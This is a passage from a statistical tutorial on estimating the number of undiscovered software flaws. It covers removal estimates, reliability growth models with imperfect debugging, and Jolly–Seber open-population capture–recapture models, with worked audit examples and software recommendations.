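The table applies this to the program with 200 flaws, of which the first search finds 50.

| New flaws (B) | Present at the second search | Second search finds | Estimate of N0 |
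|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 37.5 | 200 |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 250 |
| 25 | 175 | 43.75 | 400 |
| 40 | 190 | 47.5 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 50 | none |

With 25 new flaws, the estimate is 400, twice the true starting number of 200. An analyst who subtracts the 94 flaws found from 400 would report 306 remaining, when only 131 remain.

Unrecorded departures lower the removal estimate. If developers delete an old module and 15 of the 150 unfound flaws go with it, the second search finds about 34 flaws and the estimate falls to 154. B in the formula is therefore arrivals minus unrecorded departures. When the two are equal, the estimate is correct for the date of the first search.

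### What a steady stream of patches reveals

Geer suggested applying the removal method to a vendor's patches over the years, treating each patch as one flaw found and removed. If patches kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, he wrote, this might imply that flaws are too dense for removals to deplete. He added that a commercial patch can fix several flaws at once, so the number of patches is an imperfect count of the flaws removed.

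A constant rate has another possible explanation. Suppose new flaws enter at a rate of λ per month, and searchers find and fix each flaw at a rate of b per month. If S flaws are present, the number changes by λ − b × S per month. It rises when S is small, falls when S is large, and settles where b × S = λ. The program then contains λ/b flaws, and searchers find λ flaws a month, whatever the value of b. Three programs that each gain 20 flaws a month would produce the same stream of patches:

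| Rate of finding each flaw (b, per month) | Average time a flaw remains | Flaws present (λ/b) | Finds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 200 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 months | 2,000 | 20 |

A steady rate of finds measures how fast flaws enter, but not how many are present. Patching is still useful, because each program would accumulate 20 more flaws a month if the developers stopped.

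Geer's explanation could still be right in a particular case. A program with 2,000 flaws, no new ones and b = 0.01 would yield 20 finds in the first month and about 18 a month a year later. Monthly counts of this size routinely vary by four or five, so the decline would be hard to see.

An analyst can separate the explanations by watching a release that no longer receives new code, or by estimating λ and the lifetimes of flaws from the code's history. A sudden change in search effort can also help separate them. If a new tool doubles b, finds jump from 20 to 40 a month, then fall back towards 20 as the number of flaws halves. Half of the surge would fade in about three and a half months in the program with 200 flaws, but would take almost three years in the one with 2,000.

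### Are vulnerabilities dense or sparse?

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) provided the strongest early evidence that vulnerabilities are dense. Rescorla avoided the problem of new flaws by treating each release as having a fixed set of flaws and assuming that patches add none. The data came from ICAT, a vulnerability index run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the number of vulnerabilities found per quarter did not decline significantly as the releases aged. When Rescorla grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

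Pooling all the data did produce a decline, with a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla regarded this as a best case for depletion, since many of the programs were too new to contain old vulnerabilities. Such a decline can be misleading. The exponential curve fitted to the pooled data implied a total of 1,521 vulnerabilities. The data already contained 1,391, so more than nine-tenths would already have been found.

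This evidence is better than a raw patch count, but it does not show that the supply of vulnerabilities was inexhaustible. Each of the four releases had only 39 to 111 known vulnerabilities, too few to rule out a slow decline in the rate of discovery. Rescorla also had no measure of search effort apart from the number of finds. If more people examined a release as it spread, finds could have stayed level while the number of remaining vulnerabilities fell. Rescorla concluded only that the data could not exclude a constant rate, so it might be better to shift some effort from finding vulnerabilities to patching faster and recovering from attacks.

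Spring (2023) argued for a similar policy from theory in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Spring concluded that nobody can list every vulnerability in modern software and that the number of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. He recommended quick patching and systems that can withstand attacks. The theorem gives good reason to distrust any claim that a list of vulnerabilities is complete. But it concerns procedures that must work for every program, so it does not show that a particular program has many flaws, or that searchers will keep finding them at the same rate.

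According to Spring's summary, Schneier holds that vulnerabilities are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones greatly improves security. This could be true even if the supply of obscure flaws were endless. Geer leaned towards scarcity, and Spring quotes him as believing that vulnerabilities are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them.

AI bug-finders have revived the argument. In April 2026, Aggarwal and Singh applied the removal formula to two pairs of searches in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post for the security company HackerOne. Two human teams find 80 and then 60 vulnerabilities, which gives an estimated total of 320. An AI system finds 800 and then 720, which gives an estimated total of 8,000. They concluded that vulnerabilities were always dense and that earlier methods had found only a small fraction of them.

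All four counts are hypothetical, so the calculation illustrates the claim without supporting it. Even with real counts, the estimate of 8,000 would have a standard error of about 3,500. If 400 new flaws had entered between the two AI searches, the same finds would imply a starting number of 4,000. The post's better evidence is that newer models find flaws that older ones missed. When the AI company Anthropic tested its models on roughly a thousand open-source repositories, Opus 4.6 produced around 275 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, and the later Mythos produced 595. Those results suggest that earlier searches missed many flaws, but they do not show how many there were in total.

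### When repairs introduce new flaws

Software engineers often have a continuous record of the flaws they find instead of results from two separate searches. A software reliability growth model fits a curve to the cumulative number of flaws found, m(t), over testing time t. The basic version assumes that the initial number of flaws is a, that testers find each flaw at a constant rate b, and that every repair succeeds. The curve is m(t) = a × (1 − exp(−bt)), which rises steeply at first and levels off at a.

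Repairs can also introduce flaws. Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar (2023), in *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point*, set out a version in which each repair adds β new flaws on average. After m finds, the program has contained a + βm flaws in all, and a + βm − m remain. Testers therefore find flaws at the rate

dm/dt = b × [a − (1 − β) × m]

and the solution is

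m(t) = a/(1 − β) × [1 − exp(−b(1 − β)t)]

The curve has the same shape as before, but it levels off at a/(1 − β) instead of a and approaches that level at the rate b(1 − β) instead of b. An analyst can estimate these two combinations from a record of finds, but not a, b and β separately. The removal formula has the same limitation. If the n1 repairs after the first search add β × n1 flaws, its estimate also tends to N0/(1 − β).

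Suppose that the fitted curve levels off at 200 and approaches that level at a rate of 0.1 per week. After ten weeks, testers have found 126 flaws. Any of the following programs would produce this curve:

| Flaws added per repair (β) | Flaws at the start (a) | Rate of finding each flaw (b, per week) | Remaining after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.1 | 74 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 0.125 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.2 | 37 |

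In general, the number of flaws remaining is (1 − β) times the gap between the curve's final level and the number found so far. The gap is 74 in all three cases. It is the number of flaws still to be found, including those that future repairs will create. A manager can use the gap to budget for repairs without knowing β, but reporting how many flaws are in the program today requires β as well.

The scatter of the counts around the average curve might supply the missing information. *Mixture models for reliability of software with imperfect debugging* (Fakhre-Zakeri and Slud, 1995) studies a model in which each failure may introduce a new bug with some probability. When that probability is unknown, the average failure curve does not generally determine the initial number of bugs, but the full probability distribution of the counts does. But a project tests its software only once, so it gets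 a single draw from that distribution. The commonly used growth models cannot use the scatter at all, because they treat finds as a Poisson process, whose average curve determines its whole distribution.

Published values of β, the rate at which repairs introduce new flaws, vary widely. Huang, Kuo and Lyu (2007), in *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models*, cite a study by Ohba and Chou in which about 14% of repairs introduced new flaws. At that rate, an analyst who ignored β would overstate the remaining flaws by about 16%. Huang, Kuo and Lyu also fitted data from a database application in which testers removed 328 flaws over 19 weeks, and their fit implied about one new flaw per 100 repairs. Samal and colleagues assumed rather than estimated their values, using 0.2 for early testing and 0.5 for later testing.

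Huang's group and Samal's both replaced calendar time with testing effort, measured in hours of computing. Effort records are worth keeping because, without them, a week with little testing can look like a week with few flaws left to find. They don't determine β, though. If β is constant, measuring in hours instead of weeks still gives only two combinations of the three unknowns. Huang and colleagues' figure of one in 100 therefore needs support from another source, such as a review of which flaws came from earlier repairs.

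Much new code is written for reasons other than repairs. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists a growth model that accounts for this code by having flaws enter at a constant rate. The model's curve of cumulative finds eventually becomes a straight line, whose slope is the steady λ finds a month described earlier. The speed at which monthly finds approach λ can be used to estimate the number of flaws in the system. If finds start at 50 a month and decline towards 20, and half of that decline takes seven months, then b is about 0.1 and the number of flaws is settling at about 200. This estimate assumes constant effort and flaws that are equally easy to find.

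### Removal models that allow for arrivals

Ecologists face the same problem when they clear protected animals from a building site while young are being born. *Open Models for Removal Data* (Matechou, McCrea and colleagues, 2016) analysed the removal of 213 common lizards from a site in northern England. The daily catch was low in May and June, peaked in August and fell to almost nothing in October. Under a model with no births, the late peak implied that the catchers had barely reduced the population. The model estimated that 903 lizards were left, with an interval that extended beyond 10,000.

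Matechou and colleagues then added to their model a second group of lizards, of unknown size, that arrived around an unknown date. The model also allowed animals to die or leave before being caught, and the chance of capture to vary with temperature. They estimated that about three newcomers appeared for every lizard present at the start, most of them around the beginning of August. Both results agreed with what biologists knew about the species. With 95% probability, no more than eight lizards remained.

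The improvement came from two features of the data that a software project may lack. The researchers knew roughly when young lizards are born and included that in the model. The births also stopped well before the study ended, so the population was shrinking in the final weeks. The closest software equivalent is a release that takes in a large batch of new code on a known date and then receives only repairs. If new code keeps arriving until the last search, the data will have no such final decline to learn from.

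The model can also estimate an unknown number of waves of arrivals. For 741 male great crested newts caught on their way to breeding ponds, it estimated seven or eight waves and a chance of about 80% that none remained. A product with several releases during the study would need a similar model, but with known release dates. The eradicate package's *Open population models* guide shows how to use the statistical language R to fit open models to data from long removal campaigns.

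Matechou and colleagues warn against fitting such models to sparse data. If searchers catch most individuals soon after they arrive, the data contain little information about how long the others would have stayed. If some individuals are harder to catch than the model allows, the estimate is too low, and the error can be substantial when many remain. The researchers suggest analysing removal data together with separate capture–recapture data, which would provide direct evidence about detection.

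### Counters and planted flaws

In software, developers can fix a flaw and still count repeat finds of it. In recapture debugging, a developer corrects the flaw and inserts a counter at the same place. The counter records each later time the flaw would have caused a failure. These counts show how likely a search is to find a flaw that is present.

In the earlier example, a program had 200 flaws, the first search found 50, and 25 new ones then entered. The removal formula gave 400. If the developers had put counters on the 50 repaired flaws, the second search, which finds 25% of flaws, would have set off 12 or 13 of them, and the analyst could have estimated p from that share. Dividing the 44 new finds by 0.25 gives about 175, the correct number of flaws present at the second search. The new flaws don't distort this estimate, provided that they are as easy to find as the repaired ones.

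The planted flaws that Mills proposed serve the same purpose. If developers plant 20 artificial flaws before the second search and the testers find five, p is again 25%. But if planted flaws are twice as easy to find as real ones, the testers will find ten, and the estimate will fall from 175 to about 88. Counters avoid this problem because they mark real flaws, though those flaws may be easier to find than the rest.

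*Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) compares the three designs for a program with 400 flaws. The table gives the standard errors from its formulas for the same amount of testing. The last column gives the share of 500 simulated runs in which the plain removal design produced no finite estimate.

| Share of flaws found | Removal | Removal with 40 planted flaws | Recapture with counters | Removal runs with no estimate |
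|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 737 | 139 | 137 | 54% |
| 33% | 248 | 89 | 66 | 48% |
| 45% | 128 | 64 | 42 | 37% |
| 63% | 54 | 38 | 24 | 8% |
| 70% | 39 | 30 | 19 | 1% |

Removal is close to useless when testers have found less than half of the flaws, and planting a few flaws helps a great deal. Counters give the most precise estimates throughout, but they also produce more detections. Lloyd and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, which assumed that every detection, new or repeated, used the same amount of resources. In that comparison, removal became the better choice once testers had found about two-thirds of the flaws, and planting more flaws brought no further gain.

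They acknowledged that equal costs may be unrealistic. A counter records a repeat visit automatically, whereas someone has to investigate a new failure, so in automated testing the case for counters is stronger than the two-thirds rule suggests. They also assumed in the comparison that repairs never create flaws. When a program is still changing, measuring p directly is more useful, because a decline in the number of flaws found no longer reveals p.

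Counters respond only when the program runs, so they cannot record what a person would notice while reading code. Developers also tend to keep the input that exposed a flaw and rerun it after every change. Each rerun would trigger the counter and make detection look easier than it is, so the analyst should exclude those tests.

*A frailty model for detecting number of faults in a system* (Wang, Yip and Hayakawa, 2002) shows how much harder estimation becomes when flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. In simulations where flaws were removed as they were found, the method produced no estimate in 42.5% of runs, even though testers found 80% of the 100 flaws. When counters were used and testers found only 70% of the flaws, the average estimate was 103. A simpler model that treated all flaws as equally easy to find gave 73, barely more than the number already found.

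Wang and colleagues also analysed test data from a system for registering aircraft movements, in which testers had found 43 flaws. The removal data gave an estimate of 45.5 flaws, with a standard error of 2.4. The system had no counters to record repeat visits, so the researchers simulated the visits from the fitted failure rate. Adding these simulated visits gave an estimate of 45.2, with a standard error of 1.6. The smaller error shows how much counters could help if the model is right, but it is not evidence that they work in a real project.

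## The Jolly–Seber model, step by step

When developers leave some logged flaws open, later searches can find those flaws again, even if the program has changed. The Jolly–Seber model uses these repeat finds to estimate the size of a population that gains and loses members. G. M. Jolly and G. A. F. Seber derived it independently, Jolly in *Explicit estimates from capture-recapture data with both death and immigration-stochastic model* (1965). An analyst can use the model to estimate how many flaws were present at each search except the first and the last. The model also estimates what share of flaws survived between searches and how many new ones entered.

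### What a third search adds

Suppose that a first search finds 500 flaws, nobody fixes them deliberately, and a second search finds 85 of them again, or 17%. The second search may have detected 17% of the flaws present if all 500 were still in the program, or 34% if half of them had disappeared. From two searches, we can estimate only the product of the survival and detection probabilities, φ × p = 0.17.

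A third search separates the two. The numbers come from an example about marked animals in *Cormack-Jolly-Seber Models*, a set of course notes from Montana State University. Each capture history starts with a 1 because the first search logged all 500.

| Capture history | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 111 | 74 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 101 | 239 |
| 100 | 176 |

The third search found 313 of the original flaws: 74 that the second search had also found and 239 that it had missed. The model treats departures as permanent, so all 313 must have been present at the second search. The second search's detection probability was therefore 74/313, or about 24%. Dividing 17% by 24% gives a survival probability of about 72%, so roughly 360 of the 500 flaws were still in the program at the second search.

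The model estimates the survival probability for the whole population, so this calculation does not show what happened to any particular flaw. Fewster gives the example of an animal that researchers caught four times in the first five sessions and never in the next ten. It has probably died, but nobody can say when.

Estimating B, the number of new flaws, takes one more search, for a minimum of four. New flaws are those present at one search but not at the one before, so the analyst needs population estimates for two consecutive searches. Each estimate requires an earlier search to log flaws and a later one to find them again.

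### The counts and the formulas

For each search, the analyst takes five counts from the log and uses them to estimate M and N.

| Symbol | Meaning for a given search |
|---|---|
| n | Flaws found |
| m | Repeat finds: flaws among the n that an earlier search had logged |
| R | Flaws among the n that developers left open |
| r | Flaws among the R that any later search found again |
| z | Flaws logged earlier, missed by this search and found again later |
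| M | Logged flaws still present just before the search (unknown) |
| N | All flaws present just before the search (unknown) |

A flaw adds one to r or z, however many later searches find it.

Pollock (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Models*, derives M by comparing two groups of logged flaws that are in the program just after a search. One group consists of the R flaws that the search found and developers left open. Later searches find r of them. The other consists of the M − m logged flaws that the search missed, and later searches find z of those. If both groups are equally likely to survive and be found, later searches should find the same share of each:

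z / (M − m) = r / R

Solving for M gives

M = m + R × z / r

The share of this search's finds that were already on the log, m/n, should also match the share of all flaws present that were on the log, M/N. Therefore

N = n × M / m

This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula, except that it uses only the logged flaws that are still present, rather than all those logged by earlier searches. The search's detection probability is m/M.

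Just after the search and its repairs, M − m + R logged flaws remain. Survival is the share of these that are present at the next search:

φ = (M at the next search) / (M − m + R)

In total, N − n + R flaws remain after the repairs. Any flaws at the next search beyond the expected survivors must be new:

B = (N at the next search) − φ × (N − n + R)

The n − R flaws that developers fix because the search found them are losses on capture. Their number comes directly from the log, so φ describes only what happens to the remaining flaws afterwards. For example, a flaw can disappear when someone deletes a module or rewrites a function without knowing it contained one.

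### Four audits of a changing program

In this invented example, four audits each examine a new release and find half the flaws present. Developers immediately fix half the flaws each audit finds. Between one audit and the next, 80% of the remaining flaws survive and 200 new ones enter. The counts are the averages these rates would produce, so correct formulas should return the true values.

| | Audit 1 | Audit 2 | Audit 3 | Audit 4 |
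|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds (n) | 500 | 400 | 340 | 304 |
| Repeat finds (m) | 0 | 100 | 120 | 116 |
| Left open (R) | 250 | 200 | 170 | 152 |
| Left open and found again later (r) | 156 | 112 | 68 | – |
| Missed now and found later (z) | 0 | 56 | 48 | – |

For audit 2, M = 100 + 200 × 56 / 112 = 200, and N = 400 × 200 / 100 = 800.

For audit 3, M = 120 + 170 × 48 / 68 = 240, and N = 340 × 240 / 120 = 680.

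After audit 2 and its repairs, 200 − 100 + 200 = 300 logged flaws were open. Of these, 240 were present at audit 3, so φ = 240 / 300 = 0.8. The whole program contained 800 − 400 + 200 = 600 flaws after the audit 2 repairs, of which 0.8 × 600 = 480 should have survived. Since 680 were present at audit 3, B = 680 − 480 = 200. Every estimate matches the rates used to build the example.

Audit 3 led to 170 repairs, which left 510 flaws. Of these, 290 (240 − 120 + 170) had been logged, so 220 were still undiscovered.

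The two-search formula applied to audits 1 and 2 gives 500 × 400 / 100, or 2,000 flaws, but only 800 were present. Leaving out the 250 flaws that developers fixed after audit 1 reduces the estimate to 1,000. This is still too high because 50 of the 250 flaws they left open disappeared without anyone recording it. The Jolly–Seber estimate of M also excludes those 50.

Real counts vary by chance, and the usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 65 for the estimate of 800 and about 61 for the estimate of 680. Pollock repeats Seber's rule of thumb that m and r should be at least 10 for every search, but meeting it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If every count in the example were a tenth as large, audit 2 would still meet the rule, with 10 repeat finds and an r of about 11, but the estimate would be 80 flaws with a standard error of 21.

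Standard errors from small samples can also mislead. Nichols, Noon and colleagues (1981) warn in *Remarks on the Use of Mark-Recapture Methodology in Estimating Avian Population Size* that when an estimate is too low by chance, its standard error tends to be too low as well. A low estimate of remaining flaws may therefore look more precise than it is to someone deciding whether to release a program.

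Prompt repairs make the estimate less precise because they leave fewer logged flaws to find again. If developers in the example immediately fixed 90% of the flaws they found instead of half, 640 flaws would be present at audit 2, and the standard error would be about 127, or 20% of the estimate, compared with 8% before. Wildlife studies rarely lose so many marked animals. Jolly's data, which come with the R package FSA, cover 13 samples. In the first 12, researchers caught animals 1,975 times and failed to release them only 38 times. If developers fix every flaw as soon as they find it, R, r and z are all zero and the formula for M is undefined, so the analyst has to use a removal method.

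### What the model assumes about flaws

Nichols and colleagues list seven assumptions, most of which apply to software with little change. As in the two-search estimate, all flaws must be equally easy to find within a search, and searchers must recognise when a flaw has been found before. All flaws must also be equally likely to survive from one search to the next, and a flaw that leaves the program must not return.

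Each search should be short compared with the time between searches. If an audit takes three weeks and the developers change the program every night, the set of flaws changes during the search and N has no single value. Auditors can avoid this by working on one fixed build. Another set of course notes, Montana State University's *Estimating abundance & recruitment with mark-recapture methods*, adds that the study area must stay the same size. If an audit team starts examining an extra component, it will find flaws that were there all along, and the model will count them as new.

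The list also requires every find to have the same chance of being left open, but the Montana notes allow one release probability for newly caught animals and another for recaptured ones. Developers can therefore fix new finds more often than old ones without violating the model, as long as their choices are unrelated to how easily a later search would find each flaw. If they leave open mainly the flaws that are hard to find, r will be low relative to the number left open, and the estimates of M and N will be too high.

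The timing of repairs can cause a larger error. Suppose that shortly after audit 2, the developers fix 100 of the 200 flaws they had left open, but the analyst still uses R = 200. Later audits find only 56 of those flaws again instead of 112. The formula then gives M = 100 + 200 × 56 / 56 = 300 and N = 1,200, which is 50% more than the 800 flaws present. Setting R to 100 gives the correct estimates. R should exclude every flaw that was fixed because an audit found it, even if the fix came a week or two later.

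A different error arises if the developers fix flaws from the whole backlog, regardless of which audit last found them. Suppose they fix half of the 300 logged flaws that were open after audit 2. A logged flaw is equally likely to be fixed whether audit 2 found it or missed it, so the estimate for audit 2 is still 800. The estimate for audit 3 is also correct, at 560. But only 120 of the 300 logged flaws survive, a rate of 0.4, while undiscovered flaws still survive at a rate of 0.8. Applying 0.4 to all 600 open flaws gives B = 560 − 240 = 320, although only 200 new flaws entered.

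An analyst who knows about the 150 backlog repairs can subtract them from both totals. If the repairs happened soon after audit 2, survival becomes 120 / 150, or 0.8, and the number of new flaws becomes 560 − 0.8 × 450, or 200. Without those records, the population estimates would still be usable, but a manager might blame the developers for 120 flaws they never introduced.

Finally, the fate of one flaw should not depend on the fate of another. *Approaches for the direct estimation of λ, and demographic contributions to λ* (Nichols and Hines, 2002) includes this assumption in its list. Software often violates it, because deleting one module can remove 30 flaws together. If modules are deleted without regard to which flaws have been logged, this does not bias the estimates, but it does make them more variable than the standard errors suggest.

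### Why the newest version has no estimate

The model gives no population estimate for the first search, because no flaws had been logged before it, or for the last, because there is no later search in which flaws could be found again. With K searches, it estimates N for searches 2 to K − 1, survival for every interval except the last, and B for every interval except the first and the last. The Montana notes reproduce a wildlife study with six trapping sessions, which yielded four population estimates and three estimates of new arrivals.

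The missing final estimate is usually the one that matters most for a release decision. In the example, 290 logged flaws were open after audit 3 and its repairs, and audit 4 found 116 of them, or 40%. That figure is again the product of survival and detection, and many combinations of the two would produce it.

| Survival from audit 3 to audit 4 | Detection at audit 4 | Flaws present at audit 4 | Undiscovered after audit 4 |
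|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 760 | 282 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 608 | 188 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 456 | 94 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 304 | 0 |

All four rows fit the counts equally well. A manager cannot tell from the audits alone whether release 4 contains no undiscovered flaws or 282. A fifth audit would settle this, but the developers may have shipped release 5 by then.

One response is to assume that audit 4 was as thorough as the earlier ones. Audits 2 and 3 both had a detection probability of 0.5, and using that value for audit 4 gives an estimate of 608 flaws, which is the true number. This assumption is reasonable when the same people use the same methods for the same number of hours. It is much harder to defend if the auditors switched to a better AI model before audit 4. If audit 4 had detected two-thirds of the flaws, assuming one-half would double the estimate of undiscovered flaws, from 94 to 188.

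As with two searches, it is better to retest the logged flaws on the new build. Running a saved test on release 4 for each of the 290 open flaws would show that 232 were still present, so M = 232 and N = 304 × 232 / 116 = 608. This method requires no later audit and no assumed detection probability. Each test must reproduce the flaw itself and not just one route to it, or M will be too low.

User reports could provide the later finds instead. Pollock quotes Jolly's suggestion that a separate organisation, including untrained people, could record recaptures continuously, since the exact date of a recapture does not matter. Suppose that in the month after audit 4, users report 15 of the 152 flaws that the audit found and developers left open, along with 12 of the logged flaws that the audit missed. Then M = 116 + 152 × 12 / 15, or about 238, and N is about 623, with a standard error of about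 120. The estimate is rough, but it is available within a month. Someone must match new reports to logged flaws, and both groups of flaws must be equally likely to affect users.

Auditors could also search the same version several times. The Montana notes recommend this for a related problem. Researchers cannot use recaptures to estimate the detection probability of newborn animals, because no earlier session could have marked them. The model has to assume that new flaws are as easy to find as old ones. If the 200 flaws that entered before audit 3 had been half as easy to find, the audit would have found 290 flaws instead of 340. The estimate would have been 580 when 680 were present, and the 100 missing flaws would all have been in the newest code.

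### Later versions of the model

Researchers have since rewritten the model in several ways. Most versions use the same capture histories but estimate different quantities from them.

The Cormack–Jolly–Seber model considers only what happens to an animal after its first capture. Nichols and Hines illustrate it with the history 011010. Once the animal has been caught in session 2, the probability of the rest of its history is

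φ2 × p3 × φ3 × (1 − p4) × φ4 × p5 × χ5

Here φ2 is survival from session 2 to session 3, p3 is detection in session 3, and so on. The last term, χ5, is the probability that nobody sees the animal after session 5, either because it left or because it stayed but went undetected in session 6. A computer program looks for the values that make all the observed histories most probable.

This version estimates survival and detection, but not population size or new arrivals. It suits a team that wants to know how long known flaws remain in its product. It is also more robust to unequal detectability. According to Pollock, other researchers' simulations found that this problem could make population estimates much too low but affected survival estimates far less.

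Schwarz and Arnason's 1996 version adds the superpopulation, which is the total number of members present during at least one search. In the four-audit example, 1,000 flaws are present at audit 1 and 200 new ones enter before each of the three later audits, so the superpopulation is 1,600. Each flaw has a probability of entering before a given audit, and these probabilities add up to one. Here they are 62.5% for audit 1 and 12.5% for each later audit. The superpopulation is close to the number of flaws that existed during the study, but it leaves out any that came and went between two audits.

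The superpopulation form does not solve the problem of the first and last searches. Nichols and Hines explain that the analyst has to add constraints when all the probabilities can vary over time. One option is to assume that the first two searches had equal detection probabilities, and so did the last two. Another is to assume that the first and last searches found every flaw present. For the four audits, the first option gives 608 flaws at audit 4 and a superpopulation of 1,600, while the second gives 304 and 1,400. Both fit the data perfectly, so no statistical test can distinguish between them. Anyone who receives an estimate for the latest release should ask which constraint the analyst used.

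In his 1996 version of the model, Roger Pradel also analysed the histories backwards. In reverse, an arrival looks like a death, so the method that estimates survival can also estimate how long flaws have been present. Seniority (γ) is the probability that a flaw present at one search was already there just after the previous search. At audit 3, 480 of the 680 flaws were old, so γ was about 0.71.

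Dividing φ by γ gives the population's growth rate between one search's repairs and the next search. In the example this is 0.8 / 0.71, or about 1.13. The repairs after audit 2 cut the number of flaws from 800 to 600, and ordinary change then raised it by 13%, to 680. With the repairs included, the growth rate is 680 / 800, or 0.85, so the program had 15% fewer flaws than at audit 2. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for audits may find this comparison more useful than either population estimate.

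Losses on capture need care in this version. Nichols and Hines reported in 2002 that the widely used program MARK gave biased estimates from Pradel's model when researchers did not release every animal, and that the bias grew with the share they removed. A wildlife study that loses 2% of its captures could ignore this bias, but it would matter in a software project that fixes half the flaws it finds. According to the manual for the R package openCR, its two ways of fitting Pradel's model can disagree when there are losses. Before using any program on real data, an analyst can enter the four audits above, with their repairs, and check that the program returns 800 and 680.

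Estimating a separate survival and detection probability for every search takes a lot of data. Pollock reports that Jolly later developed versions in which survival, detection or both stay constant throughout the study, and that these can be much more precise when the assumption is realistic. Assuming constant detection also provides the estimates that are otherwise missing for the first and last searches. The gain comes entirely from the assumption, so it is safest to rely on when the searches were alike.

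Other extensions relax the assumption that departures are permanent. *Estimating temporary emigration from capture-recapture data in the presence of latent identification* (2025) includes models in which animals leave and return at random, and others in which the chance of being away depends on where the animal was before. Modelling flaws in features that developers switch off and on again would require a similar extension.

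Bayesian fitting starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed beforehand, and gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. *Estimating survival and abundance in PyMC* (Patton, 2025) fits the superpopulation form to seven years of records on the European dipper, a river bird. Researchers had caught 294 birds, and the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the superpopulation was 310, which implies that about 16 birds were never caught. Patton's Bayesian estimates agreed closely with the standard ones.

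The dippers were an easy case, because researchers caught about 90% of the birds present each year, and Patton assumed that this rate was constant. If an analyst let detection vary freely in the four-audit example, a Bayesian program would still produce a distribution for the number of flaws at audit 4. The audits would limit the number to roughly 304 to 760, but the prior would determine the shape of the distribution within that range. A prior can help when it is based on evidence, such as the results of retesting old flaws. Without such evidence, readers can mistake an assumption in the prior for something the audits measured.

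Analysts have a choice of free software for all of this:

| Program | What it fits |
|---|---|
| FSA (R package) | The 1965 formulas, from a table of counts |
| openCR (R package) | The 1965 formulas and most later versions |
| MARK | Cormack–Jolly–Seber, superpopulation, Pradel and other versions |
| marked (R package) | Cormack–Jolly–Seber and Jolly–Seber; faster than MARK on some large data sets |
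| Stan and PyMC | Bayesian versions that the analyst writes out in code |

FSA is the easiest package to start with, because its results can be checked by hand. Its formulas come from *Statistical inference for capture-recapture experiments* (Pollock, Nichols and colleagues, 1990), a monograph on open populations. In small samples, the 1965 formulas can give impossible answers, such as a survival probability above one or a negative number of new flaws. According to FSA's documentation, the monograph reset these values to one and zero, whereas the package reports them unchanged. The unchanged values are more informative, because they are a sign that the data are too thin or an assumption has failed.

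Statisticians often choose between models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Program MARK calls the superpopulation form the *POPAN Model*, and its documentation for that model warns that AIC scores are not comparable across some versions of Jolly–Seber. An analyst can still use the scores within one version to compare a model with constant survival to one with varying survival.

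### Applications to software flaws

No published study appears to fit the full Jolly–Seber model to software flaws. Software research has mostly used closed-population models, which assume a fixed set of flaws. Petersson and colleagues concluded in their ten-year review that most studies recommended a jackknife estimator, which makes this assumption. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies capture–recapture to bug reports from large groups of paid testers. It treats each batch of reports as a new capture, but all four types of model it considers are closed.

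The closest published study is probably *A dynamic capture-recapture model for software defect prediction* (Bucholz and Laplante, 2009). Earlier methods relied on expert inspectors and stopped when the product shipped. Bucholz and Laplante used defect reports from users to extend capture–recapture to the period after release. They considered the technique particularly suitable for open-source software, where expert inspection data may not exist.

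This solves one practical problem of a Jolly–Seber analysis, how to obtain finds over a long period without paying for repeated audits, but it does not by itself make the population open. In their abstract, Bucholz and Laplante say they aim to predict the total number of defects in a product, and they don't mention old defects surviving or new ones entering. "Dynamic" therefore seems to describe the supply of reports. The same is true of Okamura and Dohi (2009), in *Software Reliability Modeling Based on Capture-Recapture Sampling*. Their "dynamic capture-recapture" model follows how testers detect faults over time and combines capture–recapture with a reliability growth model. It estimates both the software's reliability and the total number of faults, and in simulations it was more accurate than both conventional approaches. Their abstract does not mention new faults entering the program.

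*Estimating Hidden Bug Count* (2014), a three-part Microsoft Research blog post by one of the company's data scientists, is a less formal source but deals with repairs and new code more directly. It compares bugs found by a product's own engineers with bugs reported by outsiders. It starts with the two-search formula and a product that never changes, then accounts for repairs and new code by using a system of differential equations to track the numbers of bugs over time. The final procedure uses separate counts of open and fixed bugs found by the engineers, by outsiders and by both.

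Like Jolly–Seber, this approach includes births and deaths, but its information comes from two groups searching continuously rather than from a series of searches that each add to the log. It therefore lacks the comparison between r and z that lets the Jolly–Seber model detect unrecorded departures.

The post also describes a useful way to recover repeat finds that repairs have hidden. The analyst lists the externally reported bugs that affect version 1.0 but not version 2.0, then checks what changed in the code. If an engineer had already fixed the same bug after an internal report, it counts as a shared find, even though nobody marked the outside report as a duplicate. In the post's example, with 40 internal finds, 20 external finds and four shared, the formula gives 200 bugs, but the post reports 100 because it divides the shared finds by the wrong total.

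An open-source project could supply the data for a proper test of the model if its developers recorded which build each report refers to, kept duplicate reports, and noted when each repair reached users. A list of fixes alone is not enough. Paina and colleagues had such a list for 17 repositories, with 2,445 bugs that were present on the starting date and that maintainers later fixed. That number is a lower limit on the bugs present, but the list gives no upper limit because it omits bugs that nobody ever fixes. With repeat finds, an analyst could estimate how many such bugs there were, at least among those that a search had a reasonable chance of finding.

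## Several searches of each frozen version

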